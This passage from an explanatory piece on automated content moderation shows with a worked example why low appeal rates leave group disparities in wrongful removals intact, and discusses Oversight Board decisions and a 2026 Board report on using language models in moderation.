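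Appeals also leave most wrongful removals in place if few people use them. In the first section's invented example, a system wrongly flagged 980 of one group's posts and 490 of another's. If people in both groups appeal a tenth of these decisions and win 80% of their appeals, the site restores 78 posts for the first group and 39 for the second. That leaves 902 and 451 wrongful flags, so the first group still has twice as many. Appeals would narrow the gap only if the group with more wrongful flags appealed or won more often.

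When a platform misses a hateful post, its author won't appeal, so someone else has to report the post and then challenge the platform's refusal to remove it. After one such challenge, the Oversight Board found in *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* that a deepfake video of a local politician contained hate speech against refugees, and it overturned Meta's decision to leave the video on Facebook. But the board decides individual cases and can review only a tiny fraction of the posts that Meta's systems pass.

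The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published on 1 October, announces research to guide the whole industry, not just Meta, on how to use language models while respecting free expression and reducing harm. In its public comment to the board, CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that monitors online antisemitism, stresses that posts need to be interpreted in context. It also complains that platforms enforce their rules inconsistently against widely followed accounts that repeatedly spread hate. A more accurate model would not fix this inconsistency if a platform detects the posts but chooses not to act on them.
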